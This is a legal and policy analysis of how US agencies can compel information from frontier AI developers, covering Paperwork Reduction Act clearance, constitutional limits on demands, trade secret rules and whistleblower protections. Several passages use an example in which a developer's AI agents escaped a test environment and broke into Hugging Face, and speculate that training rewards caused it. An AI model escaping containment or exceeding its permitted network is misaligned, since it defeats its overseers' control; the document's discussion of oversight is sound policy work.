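On January 24, 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, requested emergency approval for a survey of how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using (Baker McKenzie, *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey*, 2024). OMB approved it two days later, according to NCLA (2024), a legal group that represented the miners. A mining company and a trade association sued on February 22. The next day, a judge halted the survey as it applied to them, finding that the facts offered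 to justify an emergency probably fell "far short" (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2024). EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

On February 26, 33 days into the process, EIA dropped the emergency survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received and start over through normal clearance, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*.

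The order was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who treated likely public harm as the only ground for an emergency and did not discuss the statute's other grounds. An agency that sent questions right after a breach like the one at Hugging Face could plausibly cite an unanticipated event. An emergency would be harder to defend for general questions about internal use, because developers have used their own models for years and the agency could have started earlier.

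#### Generic clearance

A generic clearance is one approval that covers a series of similar questionnaires. The agency goes through both comment periods once, then sends each new questionnaire directly to OIRA. Mechanick says OIRA reviews each one within ten business days. There is also a five-day track, mainly for feedback on government services.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has a generic clearance for its surveys of American industry. Its renewal notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025), allows for 28,000 respondents at an average of 11 hours each. Unusually for a generic clearance, the surveys are mandatory, under section 705 of the DPA. The Congressional Research Service describes generic clearances as being for voluntary, generally low-burden questions that raise no policy issues. BIS still submits each survey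 to OMB, according to its *Supporting Statement*, so the White House can block individual surveys.

If BIS were the agency in the example, it could probably send the twenty questions on December 21. By then the DPA may have expired, which would leave BIS with an approved form but no power to demand answers. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department but would need its own clearance.

#### Individual conversations

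Officials can talk to each company separately if they ask each one different things. A helpful precedent is *Hyatt v. OMB* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor with hundreds of patent applications, argued that he could ignore several Patent Office rules on letters between patent examiners and applicants because the rules lacked control numbers.

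The court disagreed for two reasons. Although the rules applied to everyone, examiners did not ask every applicant identical questions under them. An examiner who asked one applicant how he bred a soybean plant would not ask that of the inventor of a computer component. And even if some of the rules imposed collections, OMB's regulation generally excludes a request addressed to a single person.

By the same reasoning, an official could ask OpenAI how long it took to notice that its agents had escaped in July, and ask Anthropic what it changed after finding its own containment failures. That reasoning would not cover eight letters that contained the twenty questions and differed only in the addressee. The court did not say how different the questions must be, but it rejected the government's argument that only standardized forms can be identical, so slightly rewording each question would also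 be risky. Patent applicants also approach the government first, so a court might be less lenient toward an agency that contacts a whole industry on its own initiative.

Government testing has a stronger exemption. OMB generally does not count facts that officials learn by direct observation, or through unscripted conversation connected with that observation, as information covered by the Act. When CAISI tests a model and asks the company's engineers about a strange result, it probably needs no clearance. The exemption would be less likely to apply if CAISI gave every developer the same form after each test.

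The agency could also send all twenty questions to only four of the eight developers, which is fewer than ten and not a majority of the industry. But the presumption would apply if the agency sent them to the other four within 12 months.

#### Open requests, investigations and intelligence

General requests for public comment are exempt. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) used one in September 2025 to invite views on AI from anyone interested. An agency can publish its twenty questions this way, but it cannot disregard a company's reply for omitting facts about the company. An open request is therefore a good way to collect opinions about internal use, but a poor way to find out what a particular company does.

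The Act exempts an investigation of a specific company once the agency has opened a case file on it. The exemption does not cover an inquiry into a whole industry, and opening eight identical files would look like an attempt to evade the rule. The FTC's orders for industry studies therefore need clearance if they go to ten or more companies. Its 2025 orders on companion chatbots went to seven companies. If OIRA refuses clearance, the FTC's members can overrule it by majority vote because the FTC is an independent commission. The Commerce Department does not have this power.

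Intelligence activities are exempt as well. The NSA plausibly would not need approval to ask developers about foreign attempts to steal model weights. The Commerce Department is not an intelligence agency, so its questions about internal use of models would not qualify for the exemption.

### How long clearance takes in practice

The usually cited time from draft to approval is nine months. Mechanick takes this figure from a 2012 report by Stuart Shapiro for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The two comment periods take four or five months, and much of the rest is review inside the agency, which often takes longer than the public comment. At that pace, the agency in the example would get approval in early September 2027 and answers in October. The figure is old and covers all kinds of forms, so it is only a rough guide for a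 questionnaire on AI.

The public rarely comments on proposed questionnaires. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, estimated that about 7 percent of 60-day notices in a 2004 sample drew any comments, and Shapiro found 8.7 percent in 2012. Mechanick gives no approval rate, but outright refusals are probably uncommon, since Shapiro estimated that OMB improves only a few hundred of the few thousand questionnaires it reviews each year, and it renews many without change.

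There is no documented case of the PRA delaying a request to a frontier developer, so its effect on AI can only be inferred from how it works elsewhere. The best-known request, a mandatory survey from BIS, seems to have avoided the delay. BIS sent it 88 days after President Biden's order. The two comment periods alone take 90 days, so BIS cannot have begun and completed full clearance after the order. BIS probably used its generic clearance, which the September 2024 Federal Register notice names as the approval for the planned permanent rule.

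Mechanick says agencies sometimes abandon a questionnaire because approval would take too long, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the Act does no harm.

### Proposals for reform

Some critics want to raise the threshold of ten persons. Mechanick opposes this, giving the example that with a threshold of 50, an agency could send a long demand to every major AI company in the country without any review. That prospect appeals to officials who want information about frontier models. But raising the threshold would not be enough by itself. If OMB kept presuming that a questionnaire sent to a whole industry meets the threshold, even after raising it to 50, one sent to all eight frontier developers would still need clearance.

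Mechanick would rather shorten the process, mainly through a single 30-day comment period that overlaps with OIRA's review. In the example, OIRA's deadline would move from April 26 to February 8, saving 77 days. He would also let OMB waive public comment on the broader grounds that already apply to regulations, without the 180-day limit that applies to emergency approvals. Questionnaires that are clearly voluntary and need no check of their statistical methods could be approved in five business days. An AI questionnaire might not count as clearly voluntary if the agency sending it can also restrict the company's products.

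Congress has preferred to exempt particular programs from the Act. Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, counts 56 bills with such exemptions from 2013 to 2018, of which 8 became law, and 241 from 2019 to 2024, of which 16 became law. He objects that nobody keeps a list of exempt questionnaires, so OMB can't tell when two agencies are asking for nearly the same information.

This objection has some force for AI, because BIS, CAISI, the NSA and the FTC all have reasons to question the same few companies. OIRA has caught such duplication before, for example when the Coast Guard and the customs service required overlapping reports from ships. It also noticed that 95 percent of truck drivers' inspection reports recorded no defects, and the regulator stopped requiring no-defect reports. BIS's 2024 proposal would similarly have required a company that had reported a large training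 run to confirm, for up to seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report.

Comments can also improve a questionnaire. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, warned BIS that developers count training computations in different ways, so their figures might not be comparable. That was worth knowing, but BIS could have learned it from a few phone calls. When only eight companies will receive a questionnaire, and all of them can afford lawyers in Washington, 90 days of public notice is a slow way to learn their views. OIRA's check for duplication and unrealistic burden estimates is more useful, and OIRA can finish it in days.

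An agency could shorten future delays without waiting for Congress by applying for a generic clearance before it has anything urgent to ask. If OIRA agreed that the questions were suitable and approved the clearance in April 2027, the agency could send out new questionnaires until April 2030, each after about two weeks of review.

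## Keeping a demand within the Constitution

A developer that receives an approved questionnaire can still challenge it in court as unconstitutional. It may argue that the demand is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, forces the company to speak in violation of the First, or takes trade secrets without payment in violation of the Fifth.

Suppose Congress renews the DPA, and BIS then sends one developer an order under section 705. The company has 30 days to hand over the results of every test of biological or hacking capability it has run since July 1, 2026, on any model its staff use, released or not. The company can raise all three objections, but none is likely to defeat a carefully written order.

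### Demands for records

An agency can demand a company's records without the warrant based on probable cause that police usually need to search for evidence. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld subpoenas that a Labor Department official had sent to two newspaper publishers to find out whether they were violating the federal law on wages and hours. The official did not have to show that the publishers were probably breaking the law, or even that it covered them. By the same logic, a developer that says its model is too small for a reporting rule may have to hand over the records that would show whether it is. Companies also have no privilege against self-incrimination, and their officers can't withhold company records by claiming one.

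The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to show in detail how they were obeying a court decree on pricing, and two of them refused. The FTC had no evidence of a violation, but the Court said an agency can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is valid if:

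1. the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
2. the demand is not too indefinite;
3. the information is reasonably relevant.

BIS's order easily passes the second part because it specifies the tests, the models and the dates. An order for "all documents about safety" might not, because it could cover most of a frontier developer's engineering records. BIS's order is most vulnerable on authority, because the DPA may not cover biological tests.

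A company that finds an order too broad has to ask the agency to narrow it before challenging it in court. The salt companies never did, so the Court refused to consider whether the order was too burdensome for them.

*Morton Salt* also suggests a limit on what counts as a report. One of the companies warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file automobiles, and the Court replied that the power to demand reports did not extend nearly that far. Demanding a copy of a model's weights looks a lot like demanding the automobile. BIS would have a better argument than the FTC because section 705 covers inspection of property as well as reports. Still, an official who needs the model itself should seek a testing agreement or a clearer statute.

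The company must also have a chance to object before it faces punishment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners who refused committed a crime and had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A section 705 subpoena has this safeguard when the government asks a court to enforce it. BIS's legal position would be weaker if it sought penalties for refusal while a company's prompt objection was still pending.

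### Inspecting a developer's premises

An inspection under section 705 may be the best way to learn whether a company protects its weights as well as it says. If the company does not consent, inspectors will normally need a warrant, but they can get one without suspecting a crime. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court accepted that a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect could justify a warrant.

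Inspectors need no warrant in a "closely regulated" industry, where owners can expect little privacy. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries in its past decisions: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in these industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires that the government have a substantial interest, that surprise inspections be necessary to serve it, and that the law limit inspectors' discretion about when, where and what they search.

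Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. Developers need no federal license to train a model, and section 705 has none of the detailed rules on inspections that *Burger* requires. But Congress could change this. In *Patel* the Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. It would be hard to say the same of a company whose models can break into power grids. The industry's newness would not necessarily disqualify it either. When the Court upheld surprise inspections of mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it pointed out that a rule based only on how long the government had regulated an industry would exclude new and dangerous ones, such as nuclear power. A statute with security standards and a fixed inspection program would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Until Congress passes one,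 officials should get consent or a warrant.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. (It also limits orders not to publish research, which Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine, but BIS's order forbids nothing.) When a government makes a company publish information about its products, courts apply one of three tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them roughly as follows:

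| Test | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

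Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive *Zauderer*, so much of the litigation is about which test applies. Until recently, businesses that had to disclose facts could expect courts to apply *Zauderer*. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because they concerned abortion, which the Court considered a controversial topic. Companies now argue that many kinds of factual disclosures are controversial too.

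First Amendment challenges to disclosure laws have had some success in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the headquarters of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to discuss controversial political topics in terms the state had chosen. The court suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

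Scientific disagreement alone can make a disclosure controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because researchers disagreed about the risk. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. A statement that a model poses a serious risk of catastrophe looks more like the glyphosate warning, since experts disagree about it and the company may not believe it.

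#### Reports that only the government reads

BIS's order does not require the company to publish anything, which makes it much easier to defend under the Constitution. Governments have long compelled people to give evidence and file tax returns. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the information would go only to the Commission.

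But a demand for information can violate the First Amendment even if the government agrees to keep the information confidential. California used to require charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). Because the requirement could deter people from donating, the state had to show that it was substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. The state had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online.

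That decision protects freedom of association, which a list of test scores does not threaten. A demand for the names of users who asked a chatbot about a political movement would be much closer to the facts of that case.

A 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is a greater legal problem for officials who want to know about risk. California had required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content, and it ruled against the law even though the assessments were not for publication. It probably would have had less trouble with a demand for facts.

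#### Asking for facts

An official can reduce this danger by asking what the company did and what happened, and leaving the government to judge how bad it is:

| Risky question | Safer question |
|---|---|
| How likely is your model to cause a catastrophe? | What did it score on each biological test, and which safeguards were on? |
| Is your security adequate? | How many employees can copy the weights? |
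| How serious was the July incident? | When did the agents escape, when did staff notice, and which systems did the agents reach? |

A test score is a fact even if experts disagree about what it means. But it can mislead, because a model may score poorly if testers make little effort. BIS should therefore also ask how many attempts the testers allowed and what tools they gave the model.

This approach has a drawback, since the opinions of a company's own safety staff may be the best warning available. BIS can often still obtain those opinions by demanding risk assessments that the company has already written. Producing an existing memo does not force anyone to adopt the government's framing, and a remark in *X Corp.* about existing policies supports the same conclusion. However, companies may write fewer candid memos if they expect officials to read them.

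### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule protects trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued because federal law let the EPA publish much of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. A court following *Monsanto* would work through five steps.

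1. Is the information a trade secret? State law usually decides this. Facts that the industry generally knows do not count, and an owner loses the right by telling people who have no duty to keep the secret. A test score may have too little competitive value to qualify, while the prompts and tools that produced it might.

2. Has the government taken it? The value of a trade secret lies in keeping competitors out, so publishing it or letting others use it can destroy the property. If BIS receives a secret and keeps it, the company still has its advantage.

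3. Could the company reasonably expect secrecy? The Court considered this so important that it decided the case for most of the data.

4. Was the taking for public use? Courts rarely second-guess this. The Court accepted that competitors would benefit most directly from the use of Monsanto's data, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get products to consumers sooner.

5. Can the company get compensation? Monsanto could sue the federal government for money under a law called the Tucker Act, so the trial judge should not have blocked EPA from using the data.

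The third step turned on the rules in force when Monsanto submitted each piece of data:

| Date of submission | Rule at the time | Would later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy for safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA had to protect data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| From October 1, 1978 | The statute allowed disclosure and use by others | No |

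For the earliest period, Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court said the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway to get its products registered. Notice matters because it lets a company decide whether registration is worth submitting its data under those terms. The company loses that choice if officials announce new terms after they have the data.

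A developer that answers BIS's order is in a position similar to Monsanto's in the middle period, because section 705(d) promises confidentiality unless the President overrides it. The developer would have a weak claim to compensation if the President overrode confidentiality to warn power companies about a model, but a strong one if Congress repealed section 705(d) and BIS then published secrets it had already collected.

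*Monsanto* gives less support to a government that simply announces in advance that it will publish everything. Monsanto got a pesticide registration in return for its data, while a company that answers a BIS questionnaire gets nothing. A law could make disclosure a condition of selling a model, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit of that kind, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would say that its model is more like the raisins, but a government with alarming test results would have a good argument that the model is more like the pesticides.

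Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, found only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients without giving them a way to claim compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why this was a taking, with one reasoning that publishing a secret completely destroys the property and the other weighing the law's effects. Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, to make a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Governments may owe nothing for some takings in an emergency, but nobody has tested that argument on AI.

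### xAI's challenge to California

Both the speech and property arguments are now before the Ninth Circuit in xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

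xAI claimed that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The property claim draws some strength from timing, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. The law covers models released since January 2022, but California did not enact it until September 2024, so xAI made some of its choices without notice. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, apparently without giving much away.

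On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that xAI could sue but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also thought the list of topics probably made the law clear enough.

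Bernal was less confident about the speech claim. He classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, then applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

xAI appealed, and on November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a lawyer supporting California predicts that the state will probably win, but warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten nearly any disclosure law.

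A ruling for xAI would not automatically stop confidential reporting. xAI's property claim rests on publication, which destroys a secret, but BIS can read a confidential report without destroying the secrets in it. A win on that claim would give legislators more reason to choose confidential reports over public ones.

The effect on speech claims is harder to predict. A win for California might not help BIS much, because Bernal's reasoning depends on customers seeing the information, and they would never see a confidential report. BIS would have to rely on the government's long-standing power to compel evidence and on its interest in national security, which is stronger than an interest in helping people choose a chatbot. If xAI won under strict scrutiny, developers would cite the decision alongside *NetChoice* against any demand for their opinions, but a demand for test results would still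 be easier to defend.

### Drafting the order

BIS could improve its order in five ways.

1. Put the link to defense beside each question instead of giving one explanation for the whole order. If a judge finds the link for the biological tests too thin, the hacking questions can survive separately.

2. Ask for existing records first, identified by type, model and date. Ask the company to write something new only where the records leave a gap, and then only for facts.

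3. Name an official who can narrow the order. The company could have until day 10 to object and BIS until day 15 to reply, with everything undisputed still due on day 30. BIS should seek no penalty on a disputed item until a court has ruled, but the company should have to preserve the records in the meantime.

4. Let the company mark its trade secrets, and state which agencies may see them, for what purposes, and when the President may allow disclosure. BIS should not promise more secrecy than the law allows, since a broken promise could cost the government money.

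5. Put any questions that call for judgment, such as how worried the safety team is, in a separate letter that the company is free to ignore. A court that dislikes those questions then has no reason to block the order, and some companies will answer them anyway.

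## Receiving trade secrets and hearing from insiders

If the developer hands over its test results as BIS ordered, BIS will hold information that the company has tried to keep from its rivals. Trade secret law does little to stop BIS from demanding that information, but it restricts whom officials can share it with. The law also affects employees who approach the government on their own. They usually face more risk than the officials they talk to.

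### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), as long as secrecy gives it value and its owner protects it. Even facts an employee has memorized can qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*.

| Information | Trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
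| Model weights | Yes, unless the developer has released them | A rival with a copy has the whole model |
| Training method | Usually, until rivals learn it | It saves a rival research time and computing power |
| Test result | Sometimes | An unreleased model's score can show rivals what is coming, but a published score is not secret |
| Incident report | Mostly not | The facts embarrass the company more than they help a competitor |

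Incident reports are the most debatable of these as trade secrets. A company could argue that knowing what went wrong would help a rival avoid the same mistake. But a fact isn't a trade secret just because it embarrasses the company, and the victim of a breach already knows some of what happened.

Companies also have a reason to dislike questions about security, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that lets hundreds of employees copy its weights may struggle to show that it did so. If it later sues someone for stealing the weights, the defendant would want to see what it told BIS.

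### What trade secret law forbids

The main offense, misappropriation, covers acquiring a secret through improper means, such as theft, bribery or lying, and disclosing or using one in breach of a duty to protect it. Independently working out a rival's method is legal, as is reverse engineering. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* sets maximum prison terms of 10 years for stealing a trade secret for commercial gain and 15 years for stealing one to benefit a foreign government.

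Under section 1833(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, these rules do not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave trade secret owners a federal right to sue over misappropriation, extended the exception to those lawsuits. A developer therefore can't defeat a valid section 705 order by claiming it is trade secret theft.

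The exception covers only activity that is otherwise lawful, so it does not protect an official who bribes an engineer for a training method. It also applies to only one chapter of the criminal code, so it does not override the Trade Secrets Act, which is in a different chapter, or the constitutional rule on taking property.

A legal demand can make it easier for a willing company to share information. Developers hold secrets that belong to others, such as chip suppliers and business customers, and have often promised to protect them. Volunteering such a secret may break a contract, but many confidentiality contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, so a developer may be able to disclose it in response to a subpoena without breaking the contract.

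### The Trade Secrets Act

The rule that most concerns officials is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*, 2021). Despite its name, it also protects information about a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and confidential statistics. A test score or incident report may therefore be covered even if it doesn't meet the definition of a trade secret.

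An official who breaks the rule faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired. These penalties encourage caution, but the government has to prove that the official knew that a law, regulation or official policy prohibited the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, from an archived manual for prosecutors.

#### When the law authorizes disclosure

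The Act allows disclosures that are "authorized by law". The U.S. Supreme Court explained what this means in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The Defense Logistics Agency, which monitored Chrysler's employment practices because the company had government contracts, planned to release reports about two of its car plants. It relied on Labor Department regulations that favored disclosure. The Court held that those regulations did not authorize the release, for two reasons:

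- The department could not point to a statute in which Congress had given it power to make rules about disclosing business secrets. An executive order on equal employment did not fill the gap.
- The department had issued the regulations without first giving the public notice and a chance to comment.

An internal memo about sharing AI test results would meet neither requirement. An executive order would not be enough either, unless it rested on a statute that deals with disclosure. To have a standing right to show companies' results to power utilities, BIS needs such a statute and probably a regulation issued after public comment.

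*Chrysler* also held that a company can't sue under the Act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. Chrysler sued in 1975, on the day the agency planned to release the first documents. Nearly four years later, the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the Act barred the release.

*Free the Information* is more optimistic. It argues that many federal regulators already have the authority to obtain companies' secrets, and even to publish genuine trade secrets, when this serves the public interest. It also argues that fear of secrecy laws has left very little information flowing. This may well be true of agencies whose statutes provide for disclosure, but the argument helps BIS less, because section 705(d) normally requires secrecy.

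In an emergency, officials can often warn people without revealing a trade secret. If a test shows that a model can exploit a flaw in the software that runs water plants, the plants' operators need to know about the flaw and how to fix it, but not the model's name, its score or the prompts the testers used.

#### Passing information on

The Trade Secrets Act does not specify whether sharing information with another federal agency counts as disclosure. But the Paperwork Reduction Act lets an agency share information it has collected with another agency unless a different law forbids it. Employees of the second agency then face the same penalties for leaking the information as employees of the first.

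When Commerce needed legal advice on this before, the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that Commerce could give certain confidential export information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first finding that this served the national interest. Justice reasoned that the export law's secrecy rule was meant to keep the information from the public. Congress has since replaced that law, but BIS could make the same argument about section 705(d) if it wanted to send test results to the NSA. It should get a legal opinion before it has anything urgent to send.

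Contractors are a bigger problem. Besides federal employees, the Act names only a few groups, such as private-sector employees on loan to an agency under a particular exchange program, and ordinary contractors are not among them. If BIS hires a laboratory to check a developer's biological tests, a BIS official who sends the file without authority risks breaking the Act, but the laboratory's staff probably face no penalty under the Act for leaking it. The developer could still sue the laboratory for misappropriation if the laboratory had agreed to keep the file secret.

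The same applies to model evaluators outside the government, such as the nonprofit METR. They may also work for the developer's rivals. The simplest solution is for the government to get the developer's written consent to a named evaluator and require that evaluator to sign a contract with the same limits that apply to officials.

### Terms that developers ask for

General laws leave enough gaps that a developer will usually want a written agreement before it volunteers anything sensitive. Few of these agreements are public, but the likely requests follow from the risks:

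| Subject | What a developer would like | What an agency can reasonably offer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Safety research only, never enforcement | A list of permitted uses, with an exception for serious danger |
| Readers | A short list of names and no contractors | A list that the company can see, and a chance to object to contractors |
| Security | Protection at least as good as its own | Isolated computers, a log of who opens each file, and prompt notice of any leak |
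| Deletion | Destruction on a fixed date | Viewing on the company's computers, so that the agency keeps fewer copies |
| Staff | No jobs at rivals for a year or more | No further access once an employee starts talking to a rival about a job |

Agencies should be careful about who an agreement allows to see test results. If it lets only CAISI's staff see them, a tester who finds a serious cyber capability in a model may have to ask the developer for permission before telling the NSA. The agreement could instead name the agencies that CAISI would need to warn about each type of danger.

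Officials can't easily promise to delete a company's files, because federal records law generally forbids them to destroy records except on schedules that the National Archives has approved. Reading sensitive files on the company's own computers avoids some of this problem and leaves one fewer place from which the files could be stolen. But the company then controls the evidence, so officials should at least keep their own notes and a way to prove later which version they read.

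The request about staff addresses a weakness in the law. The Trade Secrets Act applies to someone who discloses a secret while "being an officer or employee", and its penalties include removal from office, so a tester who has left CAISI for a rival developer could argue that the Act no longer applies. Ordinary trade secret law would still apply, even to facts the tester had memorized, but a company may find it very hard to prove that a former official's idea came from its files. A long ban on working for developers would make it harder for CAISI to recruit, since it hires from the small group of people whom those developers also want.

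### Whether to collect methods at all

Governments could avoid receiving the most valuable secrets by not collecting training methods. A developer would report what its model can do, but not how it built the model. Officials who want to protect a power grid need to know that a model can attack it, but they can do most of their work without knowing how the model learned to. The agency also couldn't leak training methods it hadn't collected, and companies would have less reason to resist its other requests.

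The difficulty comes when officials need to know why an incident happened. Agents might break out of a test, for example, because their training rewarded them for finishing tasks and never penalized them for leaving the permitted network. Other companies that train agents the same way may have the same problem. Officials who know only that some agents escaped can't give those companies a useful warning, and they can't tell whether the first company has fixed the cause or just blocked one escape route.

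A reasonable compromise is to leave methods out of routine reports but keep the power to ask about them after a serious incident. Officials could first ask only about the cause, in this case how the training rewarded and penalized the agents. If the explanation doesn't fit the logs, they could inspect the relevant code at the company's offices. They would rarely need the rest of the training recipe. A complete ban on collecting methods would leave the company as the only judge of its own explanation when it has a strong interest in giving a reassuring one.

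### Employees as sources

Employees often know about a problem before management decides whether to report it, but most have signed confidentiality contracts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns.

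In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal proposes protecting whistleblowers to make companies more accountable when governments are reluctant to regulate them. Federal law gives whistleblowers limited protection. Under section 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People can also disclose secrets in court documents filed under seal.

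Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can still sue under the federal law, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed.

#### Where the immunity stops

The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and many of the risks that worry safety researchers involve no illegal conduct. An engineer who noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment had weak barriers could not have counted on the immunity when sending the design to a federal official, because running such a test is not obviously illegal. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the engineer could have suspected a computer crime and reported the same design with much more confidence, but the warning would have been less useful by then.

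Laws that regulate developers can narrow this gap, and even a weak reporting law may do so as a side effect. If a state requires a developer to follow its own published safety plan, an employee can report a breach of the plan as a legal violation to both federal and state officials.

The immunity has other limits. It covers liability under trade secret law, but does not stop an employer from firing someone. It does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract that bars people from reporting crimes. It does not excuse hacking into files the employee had no right to open. It applies to disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so an employee who sends secrets to Britain's AI Security Institute without permission can't rely on it.

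Officials who receive a tip should also be careful, because the legal definition of "improper means" includes inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. An official who listens to a volunteer and then subpoenas the company for specific records takes little legal risk. Asking the volunteer to copy more files is much riskier for both of them.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The bill would cover reports made inside or outside the company, and it would prevent companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

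Federal law already uses this standard for government employees, so a tester at CAISI who reports a dangerous model may have better protection than the engineer who built it. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee can use the standard. It is also easier to meet than the catastrophic-risk threshold in California's law. But the word "specific" could exclude some concerns about frontier AI. An engineer who can identify a flaw in a particular sandbox would probably qualify, but one who thinks the next model will be too capable to control might not.

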